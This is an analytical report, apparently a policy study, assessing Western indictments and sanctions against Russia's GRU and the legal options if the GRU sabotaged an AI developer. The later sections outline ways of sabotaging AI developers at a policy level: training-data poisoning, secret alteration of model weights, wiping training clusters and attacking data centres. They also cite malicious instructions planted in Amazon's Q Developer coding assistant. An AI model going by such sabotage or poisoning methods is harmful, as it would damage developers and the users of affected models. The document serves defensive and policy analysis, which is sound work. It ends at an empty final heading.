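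- Companies have since fixed the Windows flaw that NotPetya exploited, and many have divided up their networks.
- Attacks on that scale may just be rare. There has been only one, so a gap of nine years is not very surprising.

BadRabbit is a small piece of evidence that the measures don't fully explain why the unit's attacks became smaller. The same unit released it in October 2017, before any of the measures in the table and four months before Britain first blamed Russia for NotPetya. It spread much less widely than NotPetya, either by design or because the malware was less effective, and ESET found at the time that most of the infected computers were in Russia.

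The software developer case is more useful for judging intent, because Sandworm had the access and chose a single victim. An internal order forbidding attacks that might spread abroad would help explain that choice, especially if it were dated and gave a reason.

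## Judging whether the measures worked

The GRU kept attacking after every round of charges and sanctions, so the measures did not stop it. They may still have made its attacks rarer, milder or more expensive than they would otherwise have been. Experts have argued about this since 2018, partly because they disagree about what the measures should achieve.

### What would count as success

Scholars often distinguish three goals of sanctions. Rusinova and Martynova (2023), in *Fighting Cyber Attacks with Sanctions*, list them as coercion (making the target change its behaviour), constraint (leaving it less able to act) and signalling (telling the target and everyone else what a government won't accept). For the GRU, that gives roughly five results to look for:

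| Possible result | What to measure | Why the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer attacks | Attacks attributed to GRU units each year | Investigators find some attacks years later and others never |
| Milder attacks | Damage, victims, spread beyond the intended target | A failed attack can look like a restrained one |
| Slower or costlier attacks | Time needed to replace servers and tools; prices paid to suppliers | Few people outside intelligence services know these figures |
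| Fewer willing helpers | Volunteers who quit; suppliers who refuse work | New recruits may take their place |
| Firmer norms | Governments that join in blaming attackers; whether Russia avoids the acts they condemn | Accusers can agree with each other while Russia ignores them |

A measure can succeed by one of these standards and fail by another. If police arrest more hired arsonists and the GRU recruits replacements, each fire takes more effort to arrange, but the number of fires may not fall.

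In September 2025 RUSI, a British defence think tank, brought together officials, former officials, researchers and security companies to assess cyber sanctions. Gonzalo Saiz Erausquin, who wrote up the meeting, complained that governments often announce sanctions without making clear what behaviour they want to change. Without a stated aim, officials can call almost any outcome a success.

### Why the evidence is thin

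Outsiders can count only the attacks that somebody has discovered, and the measures affect how many are discovered. An indictment full of technical detail helps companies recognise the GRU's work, so a useful indictment may raise the count. If the hackers respond by hiding better, the count may fall while the attacks continue.

Western intelligence services presumably know more than the public. But Maurer and Hinck (2019) point out in *What's the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?* that evidence of whether charges cause disruption may stay classified. The public then hears mainly from the officials who brought the charges.

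Nobody can know what the GRU would have done in 2019 if its officers had not been charged in 2018. The next best thing would be to compare the GRU with a similar Russian agency that Western governments had left alone, but they have also blamed and sanctioned the FSB. The timing of the measures also makes their effect hard to judge, because governments tend to act after an unusually bad attack, which is likely to be followed by something milder whatever they do.

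The invasion of Ukraine makes the problem worse, since any comparison of the years before and after 2022 mostly measures the war.

### Whether charges without arrests look weak

In *The Puzzle of the GRU Indictment* (2020), Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former senior Justice Department official, criticized the October 2020 charges two days after they were announced. He thought the department was describing Russian hacking in the most alarming terms while advertising that it could not stop it. It had charged Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean state hackers for six years, but as far as he knew, none of the cases had led to a prosecution, and the attacks had grown worse. He thought other hostile governments would draw the obvious conclusion, and that repeated charges without consequences showed that the supposed norms didn't work.

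Defenders of the charges answer that saying nothing looks weaker. Adam Hickey, a Justice Department official, asked a Washington audience in October 2018 what message a foreign hacker would take if only private companies made accusations, according to CyberScoop's *DOJ official*. Replying directly to Goldsmith in *What Is the Point of These Nation-State Indictments?*, Hechler (2021) argued that past silence had made the United States look ashamed, baffled or afraid.

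Neither side offers much evidence of what foreign governments concluded. Goldsmith's claim that the charges did not stop the attacks is well supported. He also claims that they encouraged other adversaries, but he gives no example of a state that grew bolder after seeing the GRU's officers go free. He concedes that it is impossible to know whether the charges deter Russia "at the margins."

A Just Security article the same month objected instead that such detailed charges reveal how American investigators work. Aric Toler of the investigative group Bellingcat had worked out that the FBI almost certainly took the photographs on its wanted posters from FindClone, a Russian site that matches faces to social media profiles. The GRU could respond by removing its officers' pictures, which would make the officers harder for American intelligence to track. The article recommended leaving state hackers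 to the intelligence services, the military and the Treasury, and prosecuting ordinary cybercriminals.

The Concord case, in which a Russian company hired American lawyers to fight its indictment, gives this objection some support. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) noted that prosecutors lost the use of evidence they had planned to present in court after an intelligence authority decided it was classified.

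James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, replied in CSIS's *The Russian Cyber Indictments* that prosecutors remove classified material before they publish. That can't remove every clue, but Maurer and Hinck observe that waiting until a source has stopped producing intelligence may give the hackers time to change their methods or stop working for the state.

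The GRU does not seem to have become much more careful since the indictments. Journalists have found an unprotected Unit 29155 server and obtained thousands of documents about training recruits. But if the United States lost a source after an indictment, outsiders would probably never hear about it, so the indictments may have harmed American intelligence gathering more than is publicly known.

A third complaint is that indictments come too late. The acts in the 2020 indictment were on average about three years old when the grand jury approved the charges. In CSIS's *Games States Play in Cyberspace* (2021), Zhanna Malekos Smith suggested that states may be tempted to attempt bigger operations when the penalty is distant, since they get the reward long before the charges. The argument is plausible, but there is no evidence that anyone in the GRU reasons this way. She proposed adding quicker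 measures, such as the messages US Cyber Command began sending Russian operatives in October 2018 to tell them it knew their real names. *The Washington Post* reported the messages, but their effect on the recipients is unknown.

### What defenders say charges achieve

Lewis's main claim was that the Russian government "hates" indictments and regularly warns its hackers not to travel once the United States has charged them. He gave no source. If he is right, Moscow takes the risk of arrest seriously, but hackers can easily avoid it by not traveling, and can go on working. Lewis called charges an essential first step that would not be enough alone.

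Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, made a narrower claim that is easier to check. On the day the United States charged the officers caught in The Hague, he said they had been travelling to break into well-defended targets and could no longer do so, as C4ISRNET's *Is the US legal system an effective cyber deterrent* (2018) reported. He seems to have been right about those men. The charges did less to limit the GRU as a whole, because it could send officers nobody had named, and it later found a way to reach a target's Wi-Fi from a neighbour's computer.

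C4ISRNET also quoted Sean Kanuck, a former American intelligence official, who wondered whether exposure might hurt hackers' careers and put talented people off the work. Evgenii Serebriakov, one of the men from The Hague, was later promoted to head Sandworm, which suggests that exposure need not end a GRU career. His case is little help in judging whether it kept others from applying.

Kanuck doubted that exposure would work on a state that wanted the world to notice some of its attacks. At the same event Kevin Mandia, then head of the security firm FireEye, said that until 2015 Russian hackers would leave a network as soon as they realised someone had spotted them, but that they had since become noisier and less careful about cleaning up. This change weakens the argument for naming hackers, because people who have stopped hiding have less to lose from exposure. It happened before the United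 States had charged any GRU officers, so the charges can't have caused it.

Maurer and Hinck make the broadest argument for charges, and the one that depends least on deterrence. They counted 24 American cases since 2013 against 93 foreigners for hacking or online influence operations linked to states. Prosecutors brought 16 of those cases after January 2017. Officials cite aims such as putting pressure on states, strengthening norms and getting redress for victims. Maurer and Hinck also credited the cases with establishing publicly who was responsible, disrupting hackers' networks and supporting other measures such as sanctions.

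They thought the public expected too much deterrence from charges, and that each new case would put less pressure on governments that had come to expect charges. They suggested treating charges as routine law enforcement and a regular consequence of using hackers.

The problem with this defence is that some of the aims are met almost automatically. Any indictment that names a GRU unit makes public who the prosecutors think was responsible. A fairer test is whether the indictment leads to something that would not have happened otherwise, and on that test the defenders have a reasonable case. Critics had faulted the allied statement of February 2020 about the attacks on Georgia for its lack of evidence, and Hechler notes that the Sandworm indictment supplied detailed allegations eight months later. European governments have also used American cases when preparing their own sanctions listings.

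More governments now make public accusations, and the norm of naming attackers seems to be getting stronger. Besides France's accusation against the GRU, RUSI lists two more from 2025, by Czechia against Chinese hackers in May and by Singapore against Chinese actors in July. There is much less sign that Russia feels bound by the norms it is accused of breaking.

### Officers are harder to move than their helpers

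A third group of experts thinks the answer depends on the target. Participants in RUSI's meeting broadly agreed that asset freezes and travel bans are unlikely to deter intelligence officers, some of whom have received praise at home. Companies that supply them are more vulnerable because they need banks and customers. Criminal gangs are even more vulnerable because partners may abandon a gang that governments have listed, an effect one participant called "toxification".

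North Korea is RUSI's clearest example of a state that has been hampered but not deterred. Its hackers still steal cryptocurrency, but sanctions and seizures have made the stolen funds much harder to turn into usable money. This kind of pressure would affect the GRU less, because the Russian state pays GRU officers whether or not their hacking makes a profit.

RUSI's account, however, is informed opinion rather than measurement. It relies heavily on unattributed remarks from one meeting, and some attendees had worked on the policies they were assessing.

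Hakmeh and colleagues reached similar conclusions in their Chatham House study of March 2026. In their action against the activist group NoName057(16), European police took down more than 100 servers and warned supporters directly that they could face prosecution. The authorities believed some of the less committed volunteers dropped out, but nobody has verified the numbers. Hakmeh and colleagues also thought Victoria Dubranova's arrest outside Russia had plausibly made other occasional helpers more nervous, but new groups have continued to appear.

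The study's bleakest finding is that there was "no publicly available evidence" that the combined disruptions, indictments and sanctions had "altered Russia's strategic reliance on cyber proxies". It covers proxies such as criminals, companies and activists, mainly during the war in Ukraine from 2022 to 2024, with some later developments. It did not test whether GRU officers carry out fewer attacks of their own, or whether a particular supplier has refused to work with the agency. Classified files might also contain evidence that is not public.

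Both think tanks argue that measures work best together and soon after an attack, which makes sense because a supplier can more easily ignore one country's sanctions than a coordinated effort by several governments, banks and technology companies. But in late 2018 governments exposed, charged and sanctioned the GRU team from The Hague within three months, and the GRU continued its operations.

Hakmeh and colleagues would answer that such campaigns have mostly spared the businesses that hackers depend on. That may be right, but it will be hard to prove, because when several measures are introduced together, nobody can easily tell which of them worked.

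### What the systematic studies show

The fullest defence of charging people who are beyond the reach of arrest is a political science dissertation from the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Facing the Faceless Adversaries*, Nguyen (2022) assembled 50 American hacking indictments of people from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, announced between January 2012 and March 2022. She selected cases, inferred the hackers' motives from their behaviour, and looked at what happened after the charges became public, but she did not run a statistical test.

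Her theory is that being called a criminal hurts people who hack for status and can spoil the fun for those who do it for thrills, while people who hack for money carry on. In her account, two Iranians behind the SamSam ransomware stopped their attacks immediately after the United States announced charges in 2018, but North Korea's money-raising hackers did not.

Only three of the 50 cases concern GRU officers, and Nguyen accepts that charges did not deter them. She attributes this to what she sees as their mixed motives of profit and a desire for dominance. This is the weakest part of her argument, because her categories of motive are flexible enough to explain nearly any result after the fact. She treats the theft of large amounts of data as a sign of profit-seeking, even in the anti-doping case, where the GRU gave the data away to embarrass its opponents. Yet she classifies SamSam, a scheme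 to extort money, as thrill-seeking.

Her figures on ordinary Russian cybercriminals are more encouraging for prosecutors. In 12 of 15 cases up to early 2020, at least one Russian defendant was arrested, convicted and sentenced. Those sentenced included Roman Seleznev, the son of a member of Russia's parliament, whom American agents arrested in the Maldives in 2014 even though the United States and the Maldives have no extradition treaty. But prosecutors sometimes announce charges only once the suspect is in custody, so published cases exaggerate the chances of an arrest. Seleznev's indictment had been secret since 2011. In GRU cases, these figures are relevant mostly to helpers who travel.

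Rusinova and Martynova reviewed at least 20 episodes between January 2015 and August 2022 in which the United States, the EU or Britain responded to a suspected state cyberattack with sanctions. Over that period, the three sanctioned more than 200 people and organisations for hacking. Rusinova and Martynova found no clear sign that the sanctions had influenced Russia's behaviour in cyberspace or imposed substantial costs on the states concerned. They concluded that cyber sanctions serve mainly as a signal.

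Rusinova and Martynova both worked at a university in Moscow, which some readers will want to weigh, though Western experts have said much the same. The study's design is a more serious limitation. They looked only at cases in which a government imposed sanctions, so they couldn't compare these with similar attacks that went unanswered or led only to charges. They also left out threats of sanctions that governments never carried out, which excludes some of the likeliest successes, since a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. And because the study covers several countries and agencies, it can't isolate the effect on the GRU.

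In *Deconstructing the U.S. Policy of Indicting Malicious State Cyber Actors*, Machtiger (2022) analysed every US indictment of state hackers published by then to work out the principles behind the policy. This helps explain American decisions, but not how the hackers responded.

A stronger test would list each GRU unit's operations by date, including those discovered years later, and check whether they changed after measures against that unit but not after measures against other units. Even then, there would be few cases, so a modest effect could easily go unnoticed.

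### China's promise of 2015

Supporters of indictments often cite China. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with stealing secrets from American companies. Sixteen months later President Xi Jinping promised President Obama that China would not conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage.

This case has something the GRU cases lack, a monthly count of attacks. The security firm Mandiant tracked 72 groups it believed to be based in China and recorded how many networks they were actively breaking into. Nguyen gives these figures:

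| Month | Active break-ins | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | 55 | |
| April 2014 | 72 | |
| May 2014 | 57 | Charges announced on 19 May |
| June 2014 | 54 | |
| September 2015 | 10 | Xi's promise |
| May 2016 | 3 | |

Nguyen credits the charges because the count began falling in May, the month they were announced, and had nearly reached its lowest point before Xi promised anything. The May timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because more than half the month had passed before the announcement, and Nguyen acknowledges that daily figures would make the case stronger. By June the count had only returned to its level of six months earlier. Most of the fall came over the next 15 months, when much else was happening in China.

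Xi was tightening his control of the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, including officers who hacked on the side. Goldsmith and Robert Williams argued in 2018 that this, along with better concealment, explained most of the apparent decline. Concealment alone is unlikely to explain it, because CrowdStrike also saw a decline while Chinese hackers were still using their old methods against important government targets. China may also have moved commercial hacking from the military to a civilian agency after the charges, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in Keitner's *Attribution by Indictment*.

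Washington had also threatened sanctions, a bigger step than criminal charges. Hechler recounts that Obama's officials were preparing them just before Xi's first state visit, and that Xi, determined to avoid embarrassment during the trip, sent a delegation ahead to negotiate. RUSI's participants likewise thought that sanctions on individual Chinese hackers had done little, but that the threat of wider economic measures had some influence.

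The improvement did not last. By 2018, experts were reporting that Chinese commercial hacking had resumed, and in 2020 the Justice Department twice charged Chinese state hackers with economic espionage.

Little of the 2015 experience with China applies to the GRU. The United States asked China to give up only theft that benefited Chinese companies, not ordinary espionage, so Xi could agree without weakening his armed forces. Western governments want Russia to give up, in the middle of a war, sabotage that it uses against countries helping Ukraine. China also had a great deal of trade with the United States to protect. Russia has already lost much of its trade with the West, so the threat of further sanctions has less force.

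### The LockBit takedown

LockBit was a ransomware business. Its operators supplied the malware and the website, and outside hackers known as affiliates used them to attack victims. In February 2024 police from more than ten countries, led by Britain's National Crime Agency, the US Justice Department and Europol, seized its servers and published some of its internal data. They also arrested affiliates and froze cryptocurrency, and prosecutors charged key figures.

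After the operation against LockBit, affiliates no longer trusted the group and its activity dropped sharply. By March 2026 it had shown little meaningful recovery, according to Hakmeh and colleagues, who conclude that the operation deterred the activity without eliminating the group. Critics took LockBit's new website, which appeared within days, as proof that such operations fail, but a group's survival does not show whether its activity has fallen.

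The police succeeded by damaging LockBit's business relationship with its affiliates. An affiliate who thinks LockBit has leaked his name can join another gang or give up crime. A GRU officer has no competitor to move to, and his commanders already know who he is, so publishing his name doesn't damage their trust in him.

A similar operation might do more harm to the criminals who sell the GRU malware and server space, because they depend on trust. The useful measure of success would be how long the GRU needs to find a replacement supplier and how much more it has to pay, since the customers of a supplier that collapses may move to another.

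The Russian government can also restrain criminals when it wants to. In January 2022 the FSB arrested suspects in the May 2021 ransomware attack that shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel supplier. Nguyen thinks Moscow wanted to avoid further embarrassment after so many Russian hackers had been convicted abroad. Diplomacy is at least as good an explanation, because Russia was then negotiating with Washington over Ukraine, which it invaded the next month. Arresting a few criminals is also easier for Moscow than calling off its own military intelligence agency.

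## Which measures the law would allow if an AI developer were sabotaged

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of the GRU sabotaging a company that develops AI models.

Some Russian operations have resembled sabotage of an AI developer without amounting to it. According to Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, a group linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, used Anthropic's model Claude against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. The hackers misused the company's product but did not sabotage the company. Russia has also struck data centres in Ukraine, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, but it is at war with Ukraine.

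Nobody has had to apply the rules on charges and sanctions to the sabotage of an AI developer. Whether some measures would be legal depends on how officials and judges would interpret laws written with power stations and banks in mind.

### Four kinds of sabotage

The GRU could wipe a training cluster, the thousands of specialised chips that work together for weeks or months to produce a model. Developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, so they would normally lose the work done since the last copy and the time needed to rebuild the machines. Hackers might also be able to stall training without deleting anything. The chips work so closely in step that losing one packet of data in a thousand can be enough, according to *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a policy paper from the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation.

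Hackers could also destroy or corrupt the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company that sells access to a model keeps copies in several places, which makes this harder. If the hackers destroyed or corrupted every copy, including backups, the company would have to train the model again.

A third possibility is to alter a model secretly, either by changing its weights or by planting false or malicious material in its training data (poisoning). The model would seem to work normally but might, for example, write insecure code for certain customers. In a similar attack in July 2025, which changed the software around a model but not its weights, an attacker slipped malicious instructions into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, Q Developer. ARI reports that users had installed the affected software 964,000 times and that only a syntax error stopped the instructions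 from running.

Saboteurs could physically damage a data centre or its power supply. The large power transformers that serve AI data centres often have little protection, and losing one could shut a site down for months. Most sites have only short-term backup power.

Attacks on data centres can do lasting damage. Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026. In September Amazon concluded that it could not restore data held only at two of the sites, though most customers had recovered using copies elsewhere. In October Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reports that cleaning soot from the supercomputers could take months and replacing damaged chips years. An American company could buy new chips more easily than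 Yandex.

### Which charges and sanctions would fit

The table shows which measures would be available if the GRU attacked an American developer whose computers are in the United States and whose customers include European businesses and public services.

| Attack | American charges | American sanctions | British sanctions | EU sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a training cluster | Yes, for damaging computers | Yes, for disrupting computers | Yes, for economic loss | Doubtful if only the company suffers |
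| Destroying or corrupting weights | Yes, and perhaps for economic espionage | Yes, for compromising stored information | Yes, for economic loss | Likely if essential services in Europe fail; otherwise arguable |
| Secretly altering a model or its training data | Yes after a break-in; uncertain if the hackers only published poisoned web pages | Yes, for compromising stored information | Probably, as a threat to security or prosperity | Possible, but a significant effect may be hard to show |
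| Damaging a data centre or its power supply | Yes, for arson, using explosives or damaging an energy facility | Not under the cyber order; yes under a 2021 order on Russia | Not under the cyber regime; possibly under the Russia regime | Not under the cyber regime; probably under the regime for destabilising acts |

The US Treasury has already blocked the whole GRU, and it can sanction anyone who acts on behalf of a blocked organisation. It could therefore sanction a GRU officer for sabotaging an AI developer without deciding whether a ruined training run meets any other legal test for sanctions.

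British prosecutors could bring charges only if the crime had a connection with Britain. The Computer Misuse Act covers impairing the reliability of data, but generally only if the hacker or the computer is in Britain, or the hacker is British. If an attack causes serious damage to the economy or national security, damage in Britain can be enough, so an outage at an American company would have to cause serious damage there to meet that standard.

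### Lost training time and lost weights

Under American computer-crime law, a victim's loss includes the cost of responding to an attack, assessing the damage and restoring data, as well as revenue lost because a service was interrupted. If a company rented 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, every idle hour would cost it $200,000, and its loss would pass the $5,000 threshold for the higher penalty in 90 seconds. A week's stoppage would cost $33.6 million. Prosecutors could also rely on damage to ten or more computers, which any attack on a training cluster would cause.

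It's less clear whether the company could count losing its lead over a competitor as a loss. The statute covers lost revenue and other knock-on losses only when they result from an interruption of service, and an unfinished model has no customers whose service could be interrupted. British sanctions law is broader because it also covers harm to a victim's commercial interests.

Destroying weights might also count as economic espionage. The federal offence covers anyone who alters or destroys a trade secret without authority, intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. The maximum sentence is 15 years, compared with 10 for damaging computers. Prosecutors would have to explain how destroying the weights benefits Russia. They could argue that setting back an American company helps Russia strategically, but the typical case involves copying secrets.

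In July 2020 the Council of the EU sanctioned Chinese hackers over Operation Cloud Hopper, a campaign of break-ins at multinational companies on six continents, citing significant economic loss. But some of those companies were in the EU. A developer that trains its models in Texas might lose just as much money without any European system being affected.

### Whether a secret change counts as damage

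Secretly altering a model after a break-in almost certainly counts as damage under American law. The statute defines damage as any impairment of "the integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information. Changing even a few weights impairs the integrity of the data, even if the model still passes all its tests. Prosecutors would not have to wait for the model to harm anyone, because the cost of the investigation alone could exceed the statute's $5,000 loss threshold.

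It is harder to prove that someone changed the model. A company can compute a short digital fingerprint of each file of weights and check later that it still matches. That doesn't help if the hackers poisoned the data before training began, because no clean version of the model ever existed. The model's behaviour doesn't prove tampering either, since ARI points out that these systems can answer the same request differently each time.

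An employee who made the change for the GRU would also be liable, because liability under this part of the statute depends on whether the damage was authorised, not on whether the person was allowed to log in. Sabotage by an employee is realistic. According to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), no federal rule specifically requires background checks for people with access to AI data centres.

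Poisoned web pages are the most doubtful case. Developers collect training data from the public internet, so the GRU could publish thousands of malicious pages and wait for a company's software to copy them. The statute requires the defendant to transmit something and intentionally cause damage without authority, but it doesn't explicitly require a break-in, so prosecutors could argue that publishing the pages was enough. A defence lawyer would answer that the company chose to copy pages anyone could read.

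The defence has a fair point. Researchers have accused Russian propaganda sites of publishing articles partly so that chatbots will repeat them. If that counted as computer damage, much dishonest publishing would become a federal crime. Prosecutors would have a much stronger case if the pages contained hidden instructions whose only purpose was to make a particular model malfunction.

To impose EU cyber sanctions, the Council would also have to show that the sabotage had a significant effect. That would be fairly easy if the altered model had put security flaws into the software of hundreds of companies. If the developer caught the change before release, the Council could instead treat it as an attempt and base its case on the harm it might have done.

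### An American company with European customers

Which EU test applies depends on who loses service. If European hospitals, banks or ministries can't work because an American model is offline, the attack affects essential services or state functions in the EU, and the company's nationality doesn't matter. The Council would still have to show that the outage was serious. Losing a tool for summarising letters would disrupt a hospital far less than losing the ability to read scans.

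If the hackers only delay an unreleased model, no European service fails, and ministers would have to rely on their power to respond to attacks on countries outside the EU. The rules refer to attacks against states, so a government opposed to a listing could object that a private company is not the United States. The Council has interpreted the rules broadly before, and an American request for help would make that objection awkward to raise. Getting all 27 governments to agree could still be harder than meeting the legal test.

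The legal framework runs until 18 May 2028, according to Digital Watch, and the current listings expire a year earlier unless ministers extend them again.

### Fires, explosives and power cuts

Physical sabotage is the easiest kind to prosecute in the United States. Under federal law, burning or blowing up a building used in interstate commerce carries five to 20 years in prison, and longer if anyone is hurt. Damaging an energy facility is a separate offence, punishable by up to 20 years if the damage exceeds $100,000, so prosecutors could still charge a saboteur who attacked only a data centre's substation. They could also charge the officer who ordered the attack from Moscow with conspiracy.

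A third federal offence covers sabotage of property used for national defence. It might apply to a data centre that runs military systems, but prosecutors would have to prove that the saboteur meant to harm the country's defence or knew that his actions would.

Britain's offence of sabotage for a foreign power is unusually broad. It covers electronic systems and information as well as buildings, and counts altering something or making it less reliable as damage. It could therefore apply to a fire at a data centre near London or to tampering with a model stored there. The saboteur's purpose must be harmful to Britain's safety or interests, which would be harder to show for an attack on a site in Virginia.

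The US Treasury could sanction those behind a physical attack under an April 2021 order on Russia's harmful foreign activities, which covers acts that undermine the security of the United States or its allies. The EU could use its regime for Russia's destabilising acts. That regime covers attacks on economic activity, so the Council would not have to decide whether an AI company is critical infrastructure. It can also apply outside Europe, and the EU has already used it over Russian operations in Africa. Britain's Russia regime fits less well, because ministers designed it mainly to respond to Russia's actions in Ukraine.

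### Whether an AI developer is critical infrastructure

American law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government divides it into 16 sectors, none of them specifically for AI. Data centres and cloud services fall partly under information technology and partly under communications, according to *Data Centers, Telecommunications Networks, and Space-Based Systems* (2026), congressional testimony from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

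The developer's status is less certain. A company that sells software could argue that it belongs to the information technology sector. But Nick Andersen, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), regards AI as something that critical infrastructure produces. He called what makes AI work, such as data centres and communications, "probably critical", according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. On that view, wiping a training cluster would be an attack on critical infrastructure, but poisoning a model's data from outside might not be.

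The position could change soon. The memorandum that sets out the 16 sectors is under review, and CISA is shifting its focus from whole sectors to the systems whose loss would do the most harm. Starks (2026) reports in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* that the agency has chosen about 100 vital companies for talks on hardening their systems.

*ЦОД — это обыденность* (2026), from the Russian trade publication ServerNews, reports that the White House removed data centres from its list of critical and emerging technologies in August 2026. That list is separate from the 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, so the removal did not end data centres' status as critical infrastructure.

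In September 2024 British ministers designated data centres, but not AI developers as such, as critical national infrastructure, the first addition since 2015. The decision gave operators a dedicated team of officials and better access to government help in an emergency, but it created no new crimes or legal duties. As introduced in November 2025, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require data centres of one megawatt or more to meet security standards and report serious incidents. The threshold would be ten megawatts for a company that uses its data centre only for itself.

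The EU's NIS2 directive, which member states had to put into national law by October 2024, sets security and reporting duties for important businesses. It covers companies that provide cloud or data centre services, but doesn't list AI developers. It also excludes data centres that a company runs only for its own use, which could include a developer's private training cluster. A developer that sells access to its models over the internet might count as a cloud provider, though the definition describes renting out computing resources and doesn't mention models. The cyber sanctions regime has its own list of protected systems, so an attack on a company outside NIS2 can still lead to sanctions.

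### What that status changes

Most of the measures described so far do not depend on whether the victim is classified as critical infrastructure. A government can publicly blame the GRU for attacking any company and expel Russian diplomats over it. Prosecutors can charge the hackers. American, British and EU officials can sanction those responsible for major disruption or for stealing trade secrets. Countermeasures would depend on whether Russia had broken international law, not on how a government classifies the victim.

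Critical-infrastructure status does affect several other things:

- Two of the grounds for American cyber sanctions concern critical infrastructure specifically.
- The State Department's standing reward for information on state-backed hackers applies only to attacks on critical infrastructure.
- American sentencing guidelines recommend longer prison terms for attacks that substantially disrupt it.
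- A 2022 law directs CISA to make companies in critical sectors report serious incidents within 72 hours.
- UN member states, including Russia, have endorsed a voluntary norm against damaging critical infrastructure, and each state decides for itself what counts.

In practice, the bigger difference may be the help a victim gets. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the American designation brings incident response, cybersecurity software and tailored threat intelligence, often for free. The American Security Project argues that because data centres have no sector of their own, no federal agency is responsible for leading a national response to an attack on one.

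Britain sorts cyber incidents by their consequences. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* (Hurel and Mott, 2025) quotes the National Cyber Security Centre's definition of a Category 1 incident, the most serious kind. The attack must disrupt essential services for a sustained period or affect national security, and it must also lead to severe economic or social consequences or to deaths. Ruining a company's training run would probably not meet this definition. An attack on a model that hospitals or the armed forces rely on might, even if the company that built it had no special status.

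Designation alone would not guarantee American developers much help either. According to FDD, CISA has reported that 40% of posts in key areas are vacant, and the president has proposed cutting another $707 million from the agency's budget.

### Why the company could not easily sue Russia

The developer could sue the hackers, but they would probably stay in Moscow and ignore the case. The Russian state has far more money to pay damages, but states are generally immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts.

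In 2018 the Democratic National Committee sued Russia over the GRU's hacking of its computers, but a federal judge in New York dismissed the claims against Russia in July 2019. American law makes an exception to foreign states' immunity for wrongful damage to property in the United States, but courts have applied it only when the whole wrongful act took place there. In 2017 an appeal court in Washington rejected a claim against Ethiopia over spyware on an American citizen's computer for the same reason. An AI developer would face the same obstacle if a GRU officer wiped its cluster from Moscow, because the officer would have acted at least partly in Russia.

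The owner of a firebombed data centre might have a better chance of suing. A law passed in 2016, mainly for the families of those killed on 11 September 2001, lets victims sue a foreign state over physical injury to people or property from international terrorism in the United States, even if the state acted abroad. The owner would have to show that the fire was terrorism, which generally means a violent or dangerous act that appears intended to intimidate civilians or coerce a government. Secretly burning down a data centre to hurt a competitor of Russia's own AI companies might not meet that definition.

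English courts can hear claims against foreign states over damage to tangible property caused by an act in Britain. In a 2024 case about Bahrain's alleged use of spyware, the Court of Appeal accepted that a foreign state hacking a computer in Britain from abroad was acting in Britain. Damaged chips are clearly tangible property, but erased model weights probably aren't.

Even a company that won a lawsuit against Russia would have to find Russian property it could seize, and embassies, military assets and central bank reserves have strong legal protection. The company would be more likely to recover its losses through insurance. In 2023 an appeal court in New Jersey ruled that an exclusion for warlike acts did not stop the drug maker Merck from claiming for its losses from the NotPetya cyberattack. But insurers in the Lloyd's market must now exclude state-backed cyberattacks that seriously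 impair a country's ability to function. If a government blamed the GRU for an attack, that might therefore help an insurer contest the claim, although an attack on one AI company would rarely cause that much harm.

### What governments and their advisers have proposed

Official statements about threats to AI companies have so far concentrated on copying, which is a different problem from an attack that destroys a model or a data centre. In April 2026 the White House's science office issued a memorandum on "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, which means questioning a model repeatedly and training an imitation on its answers. According to ARI, the office used the memorandum to tell agencies to work with companies to share information and limit the harm.

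The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 dealt more directly with security, calling for a centre where companies and agencies could share information about threats to AI, and for high-security data centres for military and intelligence work. By June 2026 the government had not produced the standards for those data centres, according to the American Security Project.

A newer White House task force says it will make sure the government protects Americans from AI's cybersecurity risks, but CISA has been missing from public discussions of it. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts warn the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

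The main proposal from outside government is to make AI its own critical-infrastructure sector. The American Security Project would limit the sector to data centres. ARI would include models, weights, chips and the companies that make them, and would put CISA in charge of cybersecurity. ARI's broader version would cover a poisoned model more clearly, but it would also include many businesses that existing sectors already cover.

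ARI bases its case on a four-part test that CISA proposed. Under this test, the businesses in a sector must provide common functions, disrupting them must cause debilitating harm, existing rules must leave the risks poorly managed, and the sector must benefit from closer coordination with the government. ARI's argument about harm is plausible because many services depend on a few companies' models.

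But Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that the space and cloud computing industries have made similar arguments for being designated critical infrastructure. He expects frontier models to get that protection eventually, perhaps as part of an existing sector, and predicts that agencies will fight over which of them should lead.

These proposals are mainly about protecting AI companies and helping them recover. No Western government appears to have said publicly how it would respond if Russia sabotaged one. Hurel and Mott urge Britain and its allies to consider faster responses to hostile cyber operations, using economic, diplomatic and covert measures as well as cyber ones, but they do not discuss AI developers specifically.

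Congress has asked the Defense Department for a study, due in December 2026, on deterring cyberattacks against American defence data systems and the infrastructure that supports them. The study could cover commercial data centres that run military software, but it probably would not cover a private company's training cluster.

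## A worked response to sabotage of an AI developer

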